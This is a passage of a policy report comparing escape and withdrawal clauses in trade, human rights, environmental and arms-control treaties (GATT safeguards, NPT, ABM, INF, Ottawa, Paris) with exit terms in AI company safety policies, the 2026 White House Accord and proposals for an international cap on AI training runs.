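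The working party also acknowledged its limits as a judge. It could not question witnesses from the American hat-making towns, and it thought governments would inevitably give more weight to their own producers' fears than an international body would. A panel reviewing a country's use of an escape clause in an AI agreement would have the same trouble, because it could not examine the secret intelligence behind the decision.

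### From compensation to proof

Governments often avoided Article XIX by pressing exporters to limit their own sales. The WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards*, in force since 1995, bans such arrangements and sets out a fuller procedure for raising barriers openly:

1. **Investigation.** A national authority gives public notice, hears importers, exporters and other interested parties, and publishes its reasons.
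2. **Injury.** The authority must find a "significant overall impairment" of the industry, or a clearly imminent threat of one. It must show that imports are the cause and must not blame them for harm that comes from elsewhere.
3. **Notification.** The government informs a committee of WTO members when it opens the investigation, when it finds injury and when it decides to act.
4. **Consultation.** Exporting countries can discuss the measure before it begins. If delay would do lasting damage, the government may impose a provisional tariff for up to 200 days, and it should refund the money if the investigation finds no injury.
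5. **Time limits.** A measure may last four years, or eight with an extension, for which the authority needs evidence that the industry is adjusting. If the measure is to last more than a year, the government has to loosen it at regular intervals.
6. **Waiting period.** The government may not protect the same product again for as long as the last measure ran, with a minimum of two years. (Very short measures have looser rules.) This is the waiting period that Bagwell and Staiger modelled.
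7. **Compensation.** The government tries to agree on compensation with the exporters, such as a lower tariff on something else. If they can't agree within 30 days, the exporters may retaliate.

Article 8 then bars exporters from taking the last step, retaliation, during the first three years if imports rose in absolute terms and the measure follows the rules. A government that proves its case can therefore have three years of relief without giving up anything.

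The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc argues that practice had moved this way long before. As Helfer summarises his work, governments invoked Article XIX 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but compensation and retaliation dwindled to a trivial role. Governments came to rely on what Pelc calls appeals to exception. A state describes the domestic circumstances that justify its escape, and the others deter false claims by challenging them before the WTO's dispute panels. Rosendorff and Milner had argued that states would use an escape clause constantly unless doing so carried a penalty. Pelc's history suggests that requiring states to prove their case can also prevent overuse.

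The political difficulty of compensation may help explain the shift. To compensate foreign exporters, a government has to open another part of its market, which harms a second domestic industry to relieve the first. A government that escapes because of pressure at home is poorly placed to do that. Compensation also does not distinguish a real emergency from a convenient one, since a rich state can compensate in either case.

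Proof also has a weakness, because it takes time to test. The United States imposed emergency tariffs on steel in March 2002. Other WTO members challenged them, the appeals body ruled against them in November 2003, and President Bush lifted them in December, when the European Union was ready to retaliate. The system worked, but American steelmakers had about 21 months of protection. The United States owed nothing for it because WTO remedies apply only to the future. If the time horizon of an unrestrained rival's AI doubled every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, it would grow about 57-fold in 21 months.

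The three-year bar makes this worse because it applies only if the measure follows the rules, and exporters may need a ruling to establish whether it does. The Cambridge commentary *WTO Agreement on Safeguards and Article XIX of GATT* describes a "natural tension" between exporters' right to rebalance and the conduct of dispute proceedings. This is tolerable for tariffs because the harm largely stops when the tariff ends, but a state that trains a powerful model during three years of relief without rebalancing still has the model afterwards.

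### Can a state judge its own security?

A government can avoid the safeguards procedure by invoking national security. GATT's Article XXI lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including war or another "emergency in international relations". The article requires no finding of injury and no compensation, and it sets no time limit. The United States has long maintained that only the state invoking this exception can judge whether it applies.

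A WTO panel first ruled on that claim in April 2019, after Ukraine challenged Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review its reasons, and the United States, which had joined the case as a third party, took a similar view. The panel disagreed, holding that it could decide whether an emergency existed because that is a question of fact. The state decides what its essential interests are and what it needs to do to protect them, but it must act in good faith, and its measures must have some plausible connection to the emergency. The panel still ruled for Russia, whose relations with Ukraine had plainly been in a state of emergency since 2014.

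The American steel and aluminium tariffs of 2018 did not pass this test. The United States justified them on security grounds, while the countries that complained said they were really safeguards. In December 2022 the WTO panels found that the United States had not acted in a time of war or other emergency in international relations, as the Third World Network reported, so the exception did not apply. The US government rejected the rulings, said the WTO should not review national security decisions, and kept the tariffs. It then appealed to the WTO's appeals body, which it had left without judges, and this prevented the rulings from taking effect. In 2025 it raised the steel tariff to 50 percent.

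Several trading partners had retaliated against the US tariffs in 2018, treating them as safeguards that entitled them to respond. In 2023 a panel ruled against China's retaliation because the United States had not acted under the safeguards rules. The United States, which had claimed a security emergency, kept its tariffs.

American negotiators would probably want the same freedom in an AI agreement. The Swiss Institute of Comparative Law notes that the United States has long used self-judging security clauses in its investment treaties, and that Canada regularly uses them too. Most disputes under investment treaties have nothing to do with security, but nearly every escape from an AI agreement would be about security, so a self-judging clause would leave very little of the cap in force.

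The 2019 ruling offers a better division of labour. Joint inspectors could establish whether a trigger had occurred, and the state could then choose its own response up to a maximum set in the agreement. A great power might still ignore a finding against it, as the United States did. But its partner would know within days whether it could respond without breaking the agreement itself, whereas China waited five years to find out.

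### Suspending rights in an emergency

Several human rights treaties also let states suspend obligations, and they rely on openness instead of payment. Under Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a government that has officially proclaimed an emergency that "threatens the life of the nation" may restrict certain liberties, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. This is known as derogation. The government must tell the other parties, through the UN secretary-general, which rights it has suspended and why, and when the suspension ends. It cannot suspend some rights, including the protections against torture and slavery. Other governments can object, and the UN Human Rights Committee reviews what states do, but governments have rarely challenged one another's derogations, and only in Europe.

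Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, in *Emergency and Escape* (2011), studied which states use these clauses in the covenant and in the European and American human rights conventions. They counted 586 derogations by 33 states, of which Peru alone filed 264. Of the countries that were in a state of emergency between 1977 and 2007, and so could have derogated, only about 20 percent did. Stable democracies whose courts could overrule the executive were the most likely to derogate, and stable democracies were also the most likely to state which rights they had suspended and for how long.

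They argue that governments file derogations mainly for an audience at home. Governments that expect voters and judges to hold them to account use the notice to show that their measures are lawful and temporary. Governments that fear neither have little reason to file one, because nobody will punish them for simply violating the treaty. When they do derogate, they tend to leave out the details and renew the suspension year after year. Democracies with strong courts also keep derogations in place for long periods, but only when they face extreme political violence.

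Neumayer's *Do governments mean business when they derogate?* examined human rights during derogations, when states suspend some of their treaty obligations, from 1981 to 2008. Autocracies violated more rights during these periods, including ones that no state may suspend, while democracies showed no statistically significant change. The clause's limits therefore seem to restrain mainly democracies, which needed restraint least.

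During the COVID-19 pandemic, far more states adopted emergency measures than derogated, according to Helfer (2021) in *Rethinking Derogations from Human Rights Treaties*. By early May 2020, only 14 of the covenant's 173 parties had filed notices. *Pandemic Pass?*, a study of human rights practices during the pandemic, finds that the states that filed were not mainly the strong democracies that the 2011 results would predict. The low rate of notice is therefore a more consistent finding than the link between democracy and honest notice, which may depend on the kind of emergency.

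If AI follows the same pattern, a clause that relies on states to announce their own escapes would work for a government with an inquisitive legislature and press, but much less well for one without. However, a state that exceeds an AI cap threatens its partners, who will watch it closely, whereas foreign governments have little incentive to investigate a suspension of rights, which mostly harms the suspending government's own people. Partners can watch only if monitoring continues during the escape, so inspection, incident reporting and the protection of models against theft are the natural candidates for obligations that no state may suspend.

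### Asking permission first

The parties to the Montreal Protocol decide exemptions collectively, rather than leaving the decision to the state that wants one. A government that can't yet do without a banned chemical nominates a use for exemption. The best-known cases were asthma inhalers for CFCs and crops such as strawberries and tomatoes for the pesticide methyl bromide. A standing technical panel, with members from governments, industry and universities, checks whether a workable substitute exists and whether the applicant has tried to reduce its use. The panel recommends an amount, and the parties decide at their annual meeting.

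The procedure was not always strict. When the general ban on methyl bromide began in developed countries in 2005, the parties let the United States use more than a third of what it had consumed in 1991, and environmental groups objected that this made a mockery of the ban. But exemptions ran for limited periods, so American growers had to keep justifying their needs while substitutes improved. By 2016, the last year of the American exemptions, the permitted amount had fallen below 1 percent of the 1991 level.

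This would suit AI projects that governments can foresee, such as a large scientific model that poses little danger. It would be useless for responding to an unexpected jump in capability, because an application takes a year or more. The protocol's separate rule for emergencies looks more promising. A country may use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide just by notifying the secretariat, and the experts review the case afterwards. The parties can trust each other with that amount because misusing it does little harm.

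An AI agreement could likewise let a state exceed the cap by a set amount for one training run just by giving notice. But the danger of a given amount of computation can jump when methods improve, whereas 20 tonnes of pesticide does about the same damage every year. After the hundredfold saving in the invented case, even a run well below the cap is enough to build the system the parties fear. The allowance would have to shrink as soon as anyone reported such a saving, which is when states would most want to use it.

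### When a rival releases first

AI companies have written something like escape clauses into their safety policies. They promise certain safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities, but allow themselves to do less if a competitor goes ahead without comparable protection. They revise these policies often, so the terms depend on the date of the version.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 contains the most developed clause of this kind. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim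 that they are. An internal safety group advises, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. No outsider has to agree, and the clause sets no date for restoring the old safeguards.

Anthropic's policy used to contain a similar provision, which also applied if a rival was about to cross a dangerous threshold. The company promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic reorganised the policy to separate what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some of the most demanding safeguards are only recommendations for the industry, so Anthropic can decline to adopt them unilaterally without an escape clause. It publishes regular risk reports instead, with outside review in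 some circumstances.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was looser still. It presented its measures as recommendations for the industry as a whole and said the company's own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It named no event that had to occur before the company could do less, and it did not require the company to announce that it was doing so.

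OpenAI's clause is the most like a trade safeguard because it includes a defined event, a finding and public notice. But in all three cases, the company judges whether its own escape is justified and can also rewrite the policy.

There is a reasonable argument for such clauses, because once a dangerous capability is freely available, one more company's safeguards protect the public less and may drive customers to the careless competitor. But the added risks accumulate when several companies reason this way. If five developers each relax their safeguards because doing so would raise the total risk by only 2 percent, together they raise it by 10 percent. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival helps, but its minimum standard still depends on the least careful developer. A single reckless release could lower the standard for everyone, and nothing in the policies would raise it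 again. States could avoid this by measuring the combined effect of all the escapes in force, and by requiring each one to end on a fixed date unless its holder proves again that it is justified.

### What could one AI power owe another?

Trade compensation works because the harm and the payment are both commercial. AI agreements have no established equivalent, so the assessment below is this report's own, drawn from the trade and naval cases.

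| What the escaping state offers | Can its partner have it before the escape does harm? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Matching relaxation | The permission, yes; the extra computing may take months | Two states now run the risk instead of one |
| Shared safety findings | Existing research, yes; results from the new model, no | The findings may show how to build the system |
| Access to computing | Yes, if the contracts already exist | A rival will not run secret work on the other side's machines |
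| Added inspection | Yes, if work cannot start without the inspectors | Inspectors see industrial and military secrets |

The timing of compensation matters more than it does in trade. In the worked example of tariff surges, a government that complied while its partner escaped lost 3 in that round. Suppose that after an AI escape the partner also loses 0.5 in every later round, because the escaping state keeps its lead. With a discount factor of 0.8, those later losses are worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 today, so the partner is owed 5, and a payment based only on the year of the escape would cover just 3. An escaping state that has become stronger as a result also has less reason to pay afterwards, because it has less to fear from its partner's complaints.

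Matching relaxation is the easiest to write, and the naval powers used it in the 1930s. It preserves the balance between the two states on paper, but a state that has to build a data centre first would need at least four months to catch up, by the construction times Finke cites. Over those months, an unrestrained rival's time horizon would slightly more than double. Matching also compensates for the wrong loss if the partner fears an accident, because a second reckless project doesn't make up for the first. It also puts countries outside the race in more danger and gives them nothing in return.

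Safety findings are valuable to a partner that worries about accidents, and the escaping state gives up little by sharing them as long as they don't reveal how to make the model more capable. But the most useful findings come from testing the new model, so the partner can't get them until the model exists. The escaping state could share its test plans and existing safety methods before training starts, then owe the rest at fixed stages. Its permission would lapse if it failed to deliver at any stage.

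Computing works better as compensation for smaller members than for a great power. A country with no frontier laboratory might accept guaranteed time on the escaping state's data centres for medicine or weather forecasting. An offset would be more useful to a rival great power. The escaping state would shut down as much computing elsewhere as it adds to the exempt project, and inspectors could check the shutdown before the project began. The offset would limit how fast the state could move overall, but it would do little if the exempt project was the only one that mattered.

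Added inspection is the compensation a partner can most reliably get in time, because the agreement can make it a condition of starting. Inspectors from the other state would have to be in the data centre, with access to the training records, before the run went above the cap. Inspection wouldn't make up for a lost lead, but it would let the partner see whether the escaping state was keeping to the purpose and size it had declared, and would give early warning if not. Secrecy is an obstacle, particularly for a military project, but a state that refuses inspectors could still withdraw from the agreement, and its partner would then at least know that the state was no longer bound by it.

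A government that imposes a provisional safeguard tariff can refund it if the tariff turns out to have been unjustified. An AI agreement could imitate this by letting a state that invokes an escape clause train a model but not use it. The finished model would stay in joint storage, which neither state could open alone, until a panel had ruled on the escape. If the panel ruled against the state that built the model, the two states would delete it together, though deletion would not remove what the researchers had learned. A state that needed the model at once, to stop a cyberattack already under way, could not wait for a ruling, so its partner would have to rely on the inspectors for that kind of escape.

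## How have states used the right to withdraw?

A state that cannot justify using an escape clause, or will not accept the inspectors who come with it, can still leave the agreement. Most withdrawal clauses require only a short letter and a waiting period, which in theory gives the other parties time to change that state's mind or protect themselves.

### Insurance, leverage and protest

A withdrawal right protects a state against a bad bargain, and the state can hold it for decades without using it. Helfer (2005) writes in *Exiting Treaties* that states also use it as leverage. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and stopped funding them. It rejoined after they had made changes it wanted. The United States also once gave notice that it would leave a convention on air travel, and cancelled the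 notice after airlines accepted higher limits on their liability to passengers.

States have also withdrawn in protest. Three Caribbean states left human rights treaties in the late 1990s because international bodies had interpreted the treaties in a way that almost abolished the death penalty in those states. Iceland left the whaling convention in 1992, founded a rival body with other whaling states, and rejoined the convention ten years later.

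Withdrawal, unlike cheating, is public and lawful. The other parties cannot punish the departing state under the treaty, but it loses its seat at meetings and its say over future rules. Helfer expects an open exit to harm a state's reputation less than a violation would, unless the state is leaving something as important as a major organisation. In *Terminating Treaties*, Helfer writes that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before its exit took effect. Together with the notice period, this rule discourages a government from quitting one day and doing what the treaty forbids the next.

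Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. The withdrawals were concentrated in a few treaties. Of 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5 percent, had lost a member. The rate of withdrawals relative to ratifications had stayed level or fallen slightly over fifty years.

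These figures show that exit is a normal part of treaty practice, but they are a poor guide to arms control. They count routine departures, such as leaving an old convention to join its replacement, but not withdrawals from two-party treaties, which covered most American and Soviet missiles. They also omit notices that a state cancelled before they took effect, which include the cases in which a threat to leave worked best.

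### Who may question a state's supreme interests?

Most arms control treaties limit withdrawal to emergencies but let the departing state decide what counts as one. The usual formula, called the supreme-interests clause, dates from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Under the version in the 1972 US-Soviet treaty on missile defences, a party could leave if it decided that "extraordinary events related to the subject matter" had jeopardised its supreme interests. It had to give six months' notice and describe the events.

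The lawyer Abram Chayes pointed out that same year that the clause lets the departing state judge every part of this test, including whether the events are extraordinary and whether they relate to the treaty. Other parties can object, but no court or panel can overrule the decision. By contrast, the WTO panel that reviewed Russia's security claim in 2019 could at least decide whether an emergency existed.

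The procedure is easier to challenge, because anyone can check whether the withdrawing state gave enough notice, sent it to the right recipients and stated its reasons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice to all parties and to the UN Security Council. The council cannot veto a withdrawal, but it can impose sanctions if it considers the situation a threat to peace. In 2009 it promised to take up any notice of withdrawal without delay.

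### North Korea leaves twice

In early 1993 international inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples, and they asked to visit two undeclared sites. On 12 March North Korea announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and accused the inspectors of bias.

The United States, Britain and Russia, as depositaries of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, publicly questioned whether North Korea's stated reasons for withdrawing in 1993 were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject. In May the Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider. The United States then opened direct talks, and on 11 June, with one day of the notice period left, North Korea suspended its withdrawal in return for American assurances against the use of force. Under a 1994 deal, it froze its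 plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors.

The freeze lasted eight years, until it collapsed in late 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the fuel shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced on 10 January 2003 that it would leave the treaty the next day. It blamed American hostility and argued that it had already completed all but one day of the notice period in 1993.

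Other governments replied that a state could not suspend its notice for ten years and then rely on it. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, but neither it nor the Non-Proliferation Treaty provides for pausing the notice period and resuming it later. If the 1993 notice had lapsed, North Korea needed to give another three months' notice, until 10 April 2003. It was also unclear whether a state that was already violating its inspection agreement could lawfully leave at all.

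Governments have never settled whether North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was valid. Finke writes that the United Nations does not recognise it as legitimate. The Security Council has broadly taken that position, since it demanded in 2006 that North Korea retract its announcement, but the treaty's members have avoided ruling on North Korea's status at their meetings. The dispute did not delay the weapons programme, and North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006.

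The notice period worked in 1993 because North Korea wanted talks and security assurances, which the United States could give. In 2003, on North Korea's reading, the other parties had only one day, and they had no offer ready. A drafter could prevent the dispute over how much notice remained with one sentence requiring a state that suspends its notice to restart the full period.

### Three American exits from arms control

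The 1972 ABM Treaty on missile defences kept US and Soviet defences small so that neither side could hope to strike first and block the other's retaliation. President George W. Bush gave notice of US withdrawal on 13 December 2001. His stated reason was that terrorists and hostile states might soon acquire long-range missiles, and that the treaty stopped the United States from developing a defence against them. Like Japan's battleships in the 1930s, this threat came from outside the agreement.

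Vladimir Putin called the US decision to withdraw from the ABM Treaty a mistake but said it did not endanger Russia. During the notice period the two governments negotiated a short treaty on cutting deployed nuclear warheads, which they signed in May 2002. The ABM Treaty ended on 13 June. The next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never taken effect. On 15 June the United States broke ground for missile interceptors in Alaska.

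The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty looked smooth in 2002 but looks worse over a longer period. In 2018 Putin unveiled several nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defences and presented them as Russia's answer to the withdrawal. Russia would probably have modernised its arsenal anyway, so it is hard to say how much of this the withdrawal caused.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States had accused Russia since 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, but Russia said the missile's range was under 500 kilometres. In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply. The demand failed, and on 1 February 2019 the United States announced that it would leave. It gave formal six months' notice the next day, citing the missile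 as the extraordinary event that the treaty required for withdrawal. President Trump had also complained that the treaty did not limit China.

The United States suspended its obligations at once, without waiting for the six-month notice period to end, on the ground that Russia had materially breached the treaty. Russia did the same, so the treaty remained in force during the notice period but restrained neither country. It ended on 2 August, and on 18 August the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have forbidden. The United States could test so soon because its engineers had begun research, which the treaty allowed, well before the notice. Russia offered a moratorium on deploying such missiles, but NATO did not believe the offer because it thought Russia had already deployed them. Russia abandoned the moratorium in August 2025.

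The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States gave six months' notice on 22 May 2020, citing Russian restrictions on flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. The treaty does not require a withdrawing state to claim that its supreme interests are at risk, but members must hold a conference within 60 days of a notice to consider its effects, which they did in July. European allies shared the American complaints about Russia but wanted the United States to stay. The United States left on 22 November.

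Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to pass their photographs to the United States, but did not get the guarantees it wanted. It gave notice of its own withdrawal in June 2021, after the Biden administration had decided against rejoining, and left that December. The treaty remains in force without the two countries whose forces it was mainly meant to make visible. The other members had time to discuss the consequences at the conference, but they had no way to prevent a second withdrawal there.

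### Leaving the mine ban before a war

The 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, lets a member leave on six months' notice if it fully explains its reasons. But a member engaged in an armed conflict when the six months end remains bound until the conflict is over. The drafters wanted to prevent states from dropping the ban when they were most tempted to use mines.

In March 2025, ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland's government followed in April. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the five states gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine as their reason, and that theirs is the largest group of withdrawals from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (Human Rights Watch, 2025) gives the dates when they sent their withdrawal notices.

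| Country | Notice given | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

At least 22 member states, the UN secretary-general and more than 100 Nobel laureates expressed concern during the notice period, and some 80,000 Europeans signed a petition. None of the five governments reversed its decision to withdraw, but the wait delayed some of their preparations. Lithuania's defence ministry said it would open official talks on buying or making mines only once the exit took effect, according to LRT's *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025). Finland, Lithuania and Poland all planned to start producing mines after leaving.

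The rule on armed conflict probably encouraged them to withdraw early. Suppose that being unable to use mines in a war would harm a state 19 times as much as a year of peacetime membership benefits it. If war would lock it into the treaty, the state does better to leave once it thinks the chance of war in the coming year is above 5 percent, because at 5 percent the expected harm (0.05 × 19) equals the expected benefit (0.95 × 1). If it could leave during a war, it would be bound for only the first six months of fighting and could wait for clearer signs of danger.

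Ukraine waited too long to withdraw from the mine ban convention. It was already at war, so it could not complete a withdrawal, and in July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention instead. The convention has no escape clause, and its members promise never to use mines "under any circumstances". At their meeting in December 2025, the other members declared that the convention does not allow suspension and asked Ukraine to keep working with them. Switzerland had already decided to object, according to Counter-IED Report.

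Ukraine has not reversed its decision to suspend the Ottawa Treaty. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Canada and the UN, among others, reject Ukraine's claim to have suspended it. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) says that the campaigners' annual monitoring report found that Ukraine was using anti-personnel mines and that Russia, which never joined the treaty, was using them on a large scale. The treaty still had 162 members in November 2026, after Lebanon joined and the five states left.

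Barring withdrawal in wartime therefore kept Ukraine a member but did not make it comply. The rule still has some value, because Ukraine remains legally responsible for its use of mines and would be fully bound again without having to rejoin. But the five countries left while at peace, and might have stayed longer if the treaty had included a limited escape clause for invasion. An AI agreement that barred withdrawal during a crisis would give members the same reason to leave as soon as they saw signs of one.

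### Paris and the election calendar

The Paris Agreement on climate change bars a country from giving notice of withdrawal during its first three years as a party, and then requires twelve months' notice. President Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave. Because the agreement had taken effect on 4 November 2016, the United States could not give notice until 4 November 2019 or leave until 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election that Trump lost. Joe Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office. Huikuri and Shim (2024), in *Never Let Me Go*, calculate that the United States was out for only 107 days, and argue that the exit clause essentially muted the real impact of the withdrawal.

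The Paris Agreement's waiting period did more to preserve American membership than American policy. Trump stopped pursuing the country's emissions target in 2017, which did not break the agreement because the targets are not binding. The waiting period delayed the formal withdrawal until the day after the 2020 election, so the next government could rejoin after a short absence, but the delay would have achieved little if Trump had won.

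Returning to the Paris Agreement was also easy, because a president can rejoin without a new Senate vote and membership begins 30 days later. The American exit from Open Skies took effect in the same month as the exit from Paris, and Biden had criticised both. But many lawyers thought that rejoining Open Skies would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and his administration decided in May 2021 not to try. A long wait before a withdrawal takes effect is more useful if a new government can cancel the withdrawal or easily reverse it.

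When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the Paris Agreement's three-year bar on withdrawal had expired. He ordered a second withdrawal on his first day, and the United Nations received the notice a week later. The exit took effect on 27 January 2026, with almost three years of his term left. He also declared in the order that the United States would consider itself free of its obligations immediately. In January 2026 he ordered a withdrawal from the parent climate convention, which could make it harder for a later president to return.

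| | First exit | Second exit |
|---|---|---|
| From announcement to effect | 41 months | 12 months |
| Presidential election in between | Yes | No |
| Time left in the president's term | 11 weeks | Almost 3 years |

The same clause applied both times. A bar on withdrawal that runs from the date of joining protects an agreement only while a state's membership is new. After that, the outcome depends on when in the political cycle a government gives notice.

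### What the other parties gained from notice

| Withdrawal | Notice | What the wait achieved |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993 | 3 months | Time to persuade: it suspended its exit |
| North Korea, 2003 | 1 day, by its own count | Nothing |
| US, ABM Treaty | 6 months | Time to prepare, and to sign a treaty on warheads |
| US, INF Treaty | 6 months | Almost nothing, since both sides had suspended their obligations |
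| US, then Russia, Open Skies | 6 months each | Time to discuss the effects, but neither stayed |
| Five states, mine ban | 6 months | A short delay in acquiring mines |
| US, Paris, first exit | 12 months, after a 3-year bar | Time for a new government to be elected |
| US, Paris, second exit | 12 months | No change in policy |

North Korea in 1993 is the only case here in which a government reversed its own decision to withdraw. The reason for leaving seems to have mattered more than the length of the notice period. Other states could address North Korea's grievance, but the United States wanted missile defences and Russia's neighbours wanted mines, and only giving up the limits on those weapons would have satisfied them. However, the list is biased towards failure, because a withdrawal notice that quickly leads to concessions attracts less attention than one that ends a famous treaty.

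A state that threatened to leave an AI cap because inspectors had gone too far might be open to a bargain, as North Korea was. A state that had found a cheap training method and expected to win the race would be much harder to persuade, and its partner would have to use the notice period to prepare. The INF case shows that this time can be of little use. If a cap covers training runs but not research or the building of data centres, the departing state can prepare to exceed the cap as soon as the notice period ends. It can act even sooner if it accuses its partner of a serious breach and suspends its own obligations, as both sides did in 2019.

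## What exit terms do AI agreements have, and what terms are proposed?

The main AI agreements in place at the end of 2026 either let a party leave within months or have no known exit terms. None of them caps what AI systems may do, so a party gains little by leaving. Two research proposals would set a cap, but they differ on how long a departing state should wait and whether it may keep its chips.

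### What exists so far

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for the companies' most advanced models: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

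Published accounts of the Accord mention no end date, scheduled review or procedure for leaving. The regular meetings are the closest thing to a review. Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the text also refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". These could one day replace the Accord.

The Accord had no deadlines either until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. A company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. The deadlines are all for starting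 something, and none of them ends the commitment or reopens its terms.

The Vienna Convention's default rules make a treaty harder to leave if it has no exit terms. But the convention covers only treaties between states. If a company's voluntary promise has no exit terms, no default rule applies, and the company can stop complying whenever it likes.

A company doesn't have to announce its withdrawal. If one of the six let its auditor's contract lapse next summer, it could call this a change of supplier or a disagreement about methods, and the other five would have no agreed moment to reconsider their own promises. A withdrawal clause with even 30 days' notice would at least require the company to say that it was leaving.

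Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no stated consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Such a company would risk public criticism, and perhaps a lawsuit if it had told investors it was complying. It would also remain subject to any law with similar requirements. The News International reports that internal controls and outside auditing appear in draft state and federal rules.

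Article 35 of the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024, lets a party leave at any time, without giving reasons, by notifying the organisation's secretary-general. The exit takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed, so a notice that arrives on 10 January takes effect on 1 May. That is quick, but leaving would allow a state to do little that it couldn't already do, because the convention sets no limit on AI capabilities and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Its main requirement is that governments protect people's rights when they or others use AI.

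The United States and China have published much less. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. By early October Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks contained that commitment, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

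Without a written text, it is unclear when such a commitment began, what would breach it or how a government would leave it. Either side can end a dialogue by refusing to attend. In July 2024, for example, China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

### Two proposals for leaving a cap

An agreement that capped AI training would need firmer terms, because a state that left it could go on to build exactly what the cap was meant to prevent. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, which has no end date, would make a departing state do three things:

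- give 12 months' notice
- remove or disable the chips the agreement covers
- remain exposed to the other parties' protective actions, which can include military force against a dangerous AI project.

The state would escape the agreement's inspections and the decisions of its Executive Council, but the others could still stop it from building superintelligence.

Finke proposes a five-year scheme that would let a state withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice and without giving up any chips. Finke considers an outsider that buys enough chips for a training run at the cap and begins to build a data centre. If construction took four months, the fastest time so far, a member that gave notice on the day it began would be free of the cap by the time the data centre opened.

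Four months is fairly short for a treaty. Finke places it at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed in 2010, so roughly seven in ten required longer. The 86 are probably the agreements with exit clauses in the sample of 142 that Helfer described, where six and twelve months were the most common periods. MIRI's 12 months would therefore be quite ordinary. But these agreements cover subjects from trade to human rights, so the comparison shows what governments are used to accepting and is little guide to what would be safe for AI.

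| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 12 months | 4 months |
| Covered chips | The state must remove or disable them | The state keeps them |
| After leaving | The others may still act against a dangerous project | The state may train above the cap |
| Main fear | A member leaves to build superintelligence | An outsider overtakes the members |

The two proposals differ over what withdrawal is for. In Finke's, it lets a member compete with an outsider. A state that left on MIRI's terms couldn't do that, because it would have just given up its chips. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, members would jointly cut off an outsider's supply of chips, impose sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt its project. Whether a member needs a quick exit therefore depends on whether the coalition could stop an outsider.

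### Notice and breakout time

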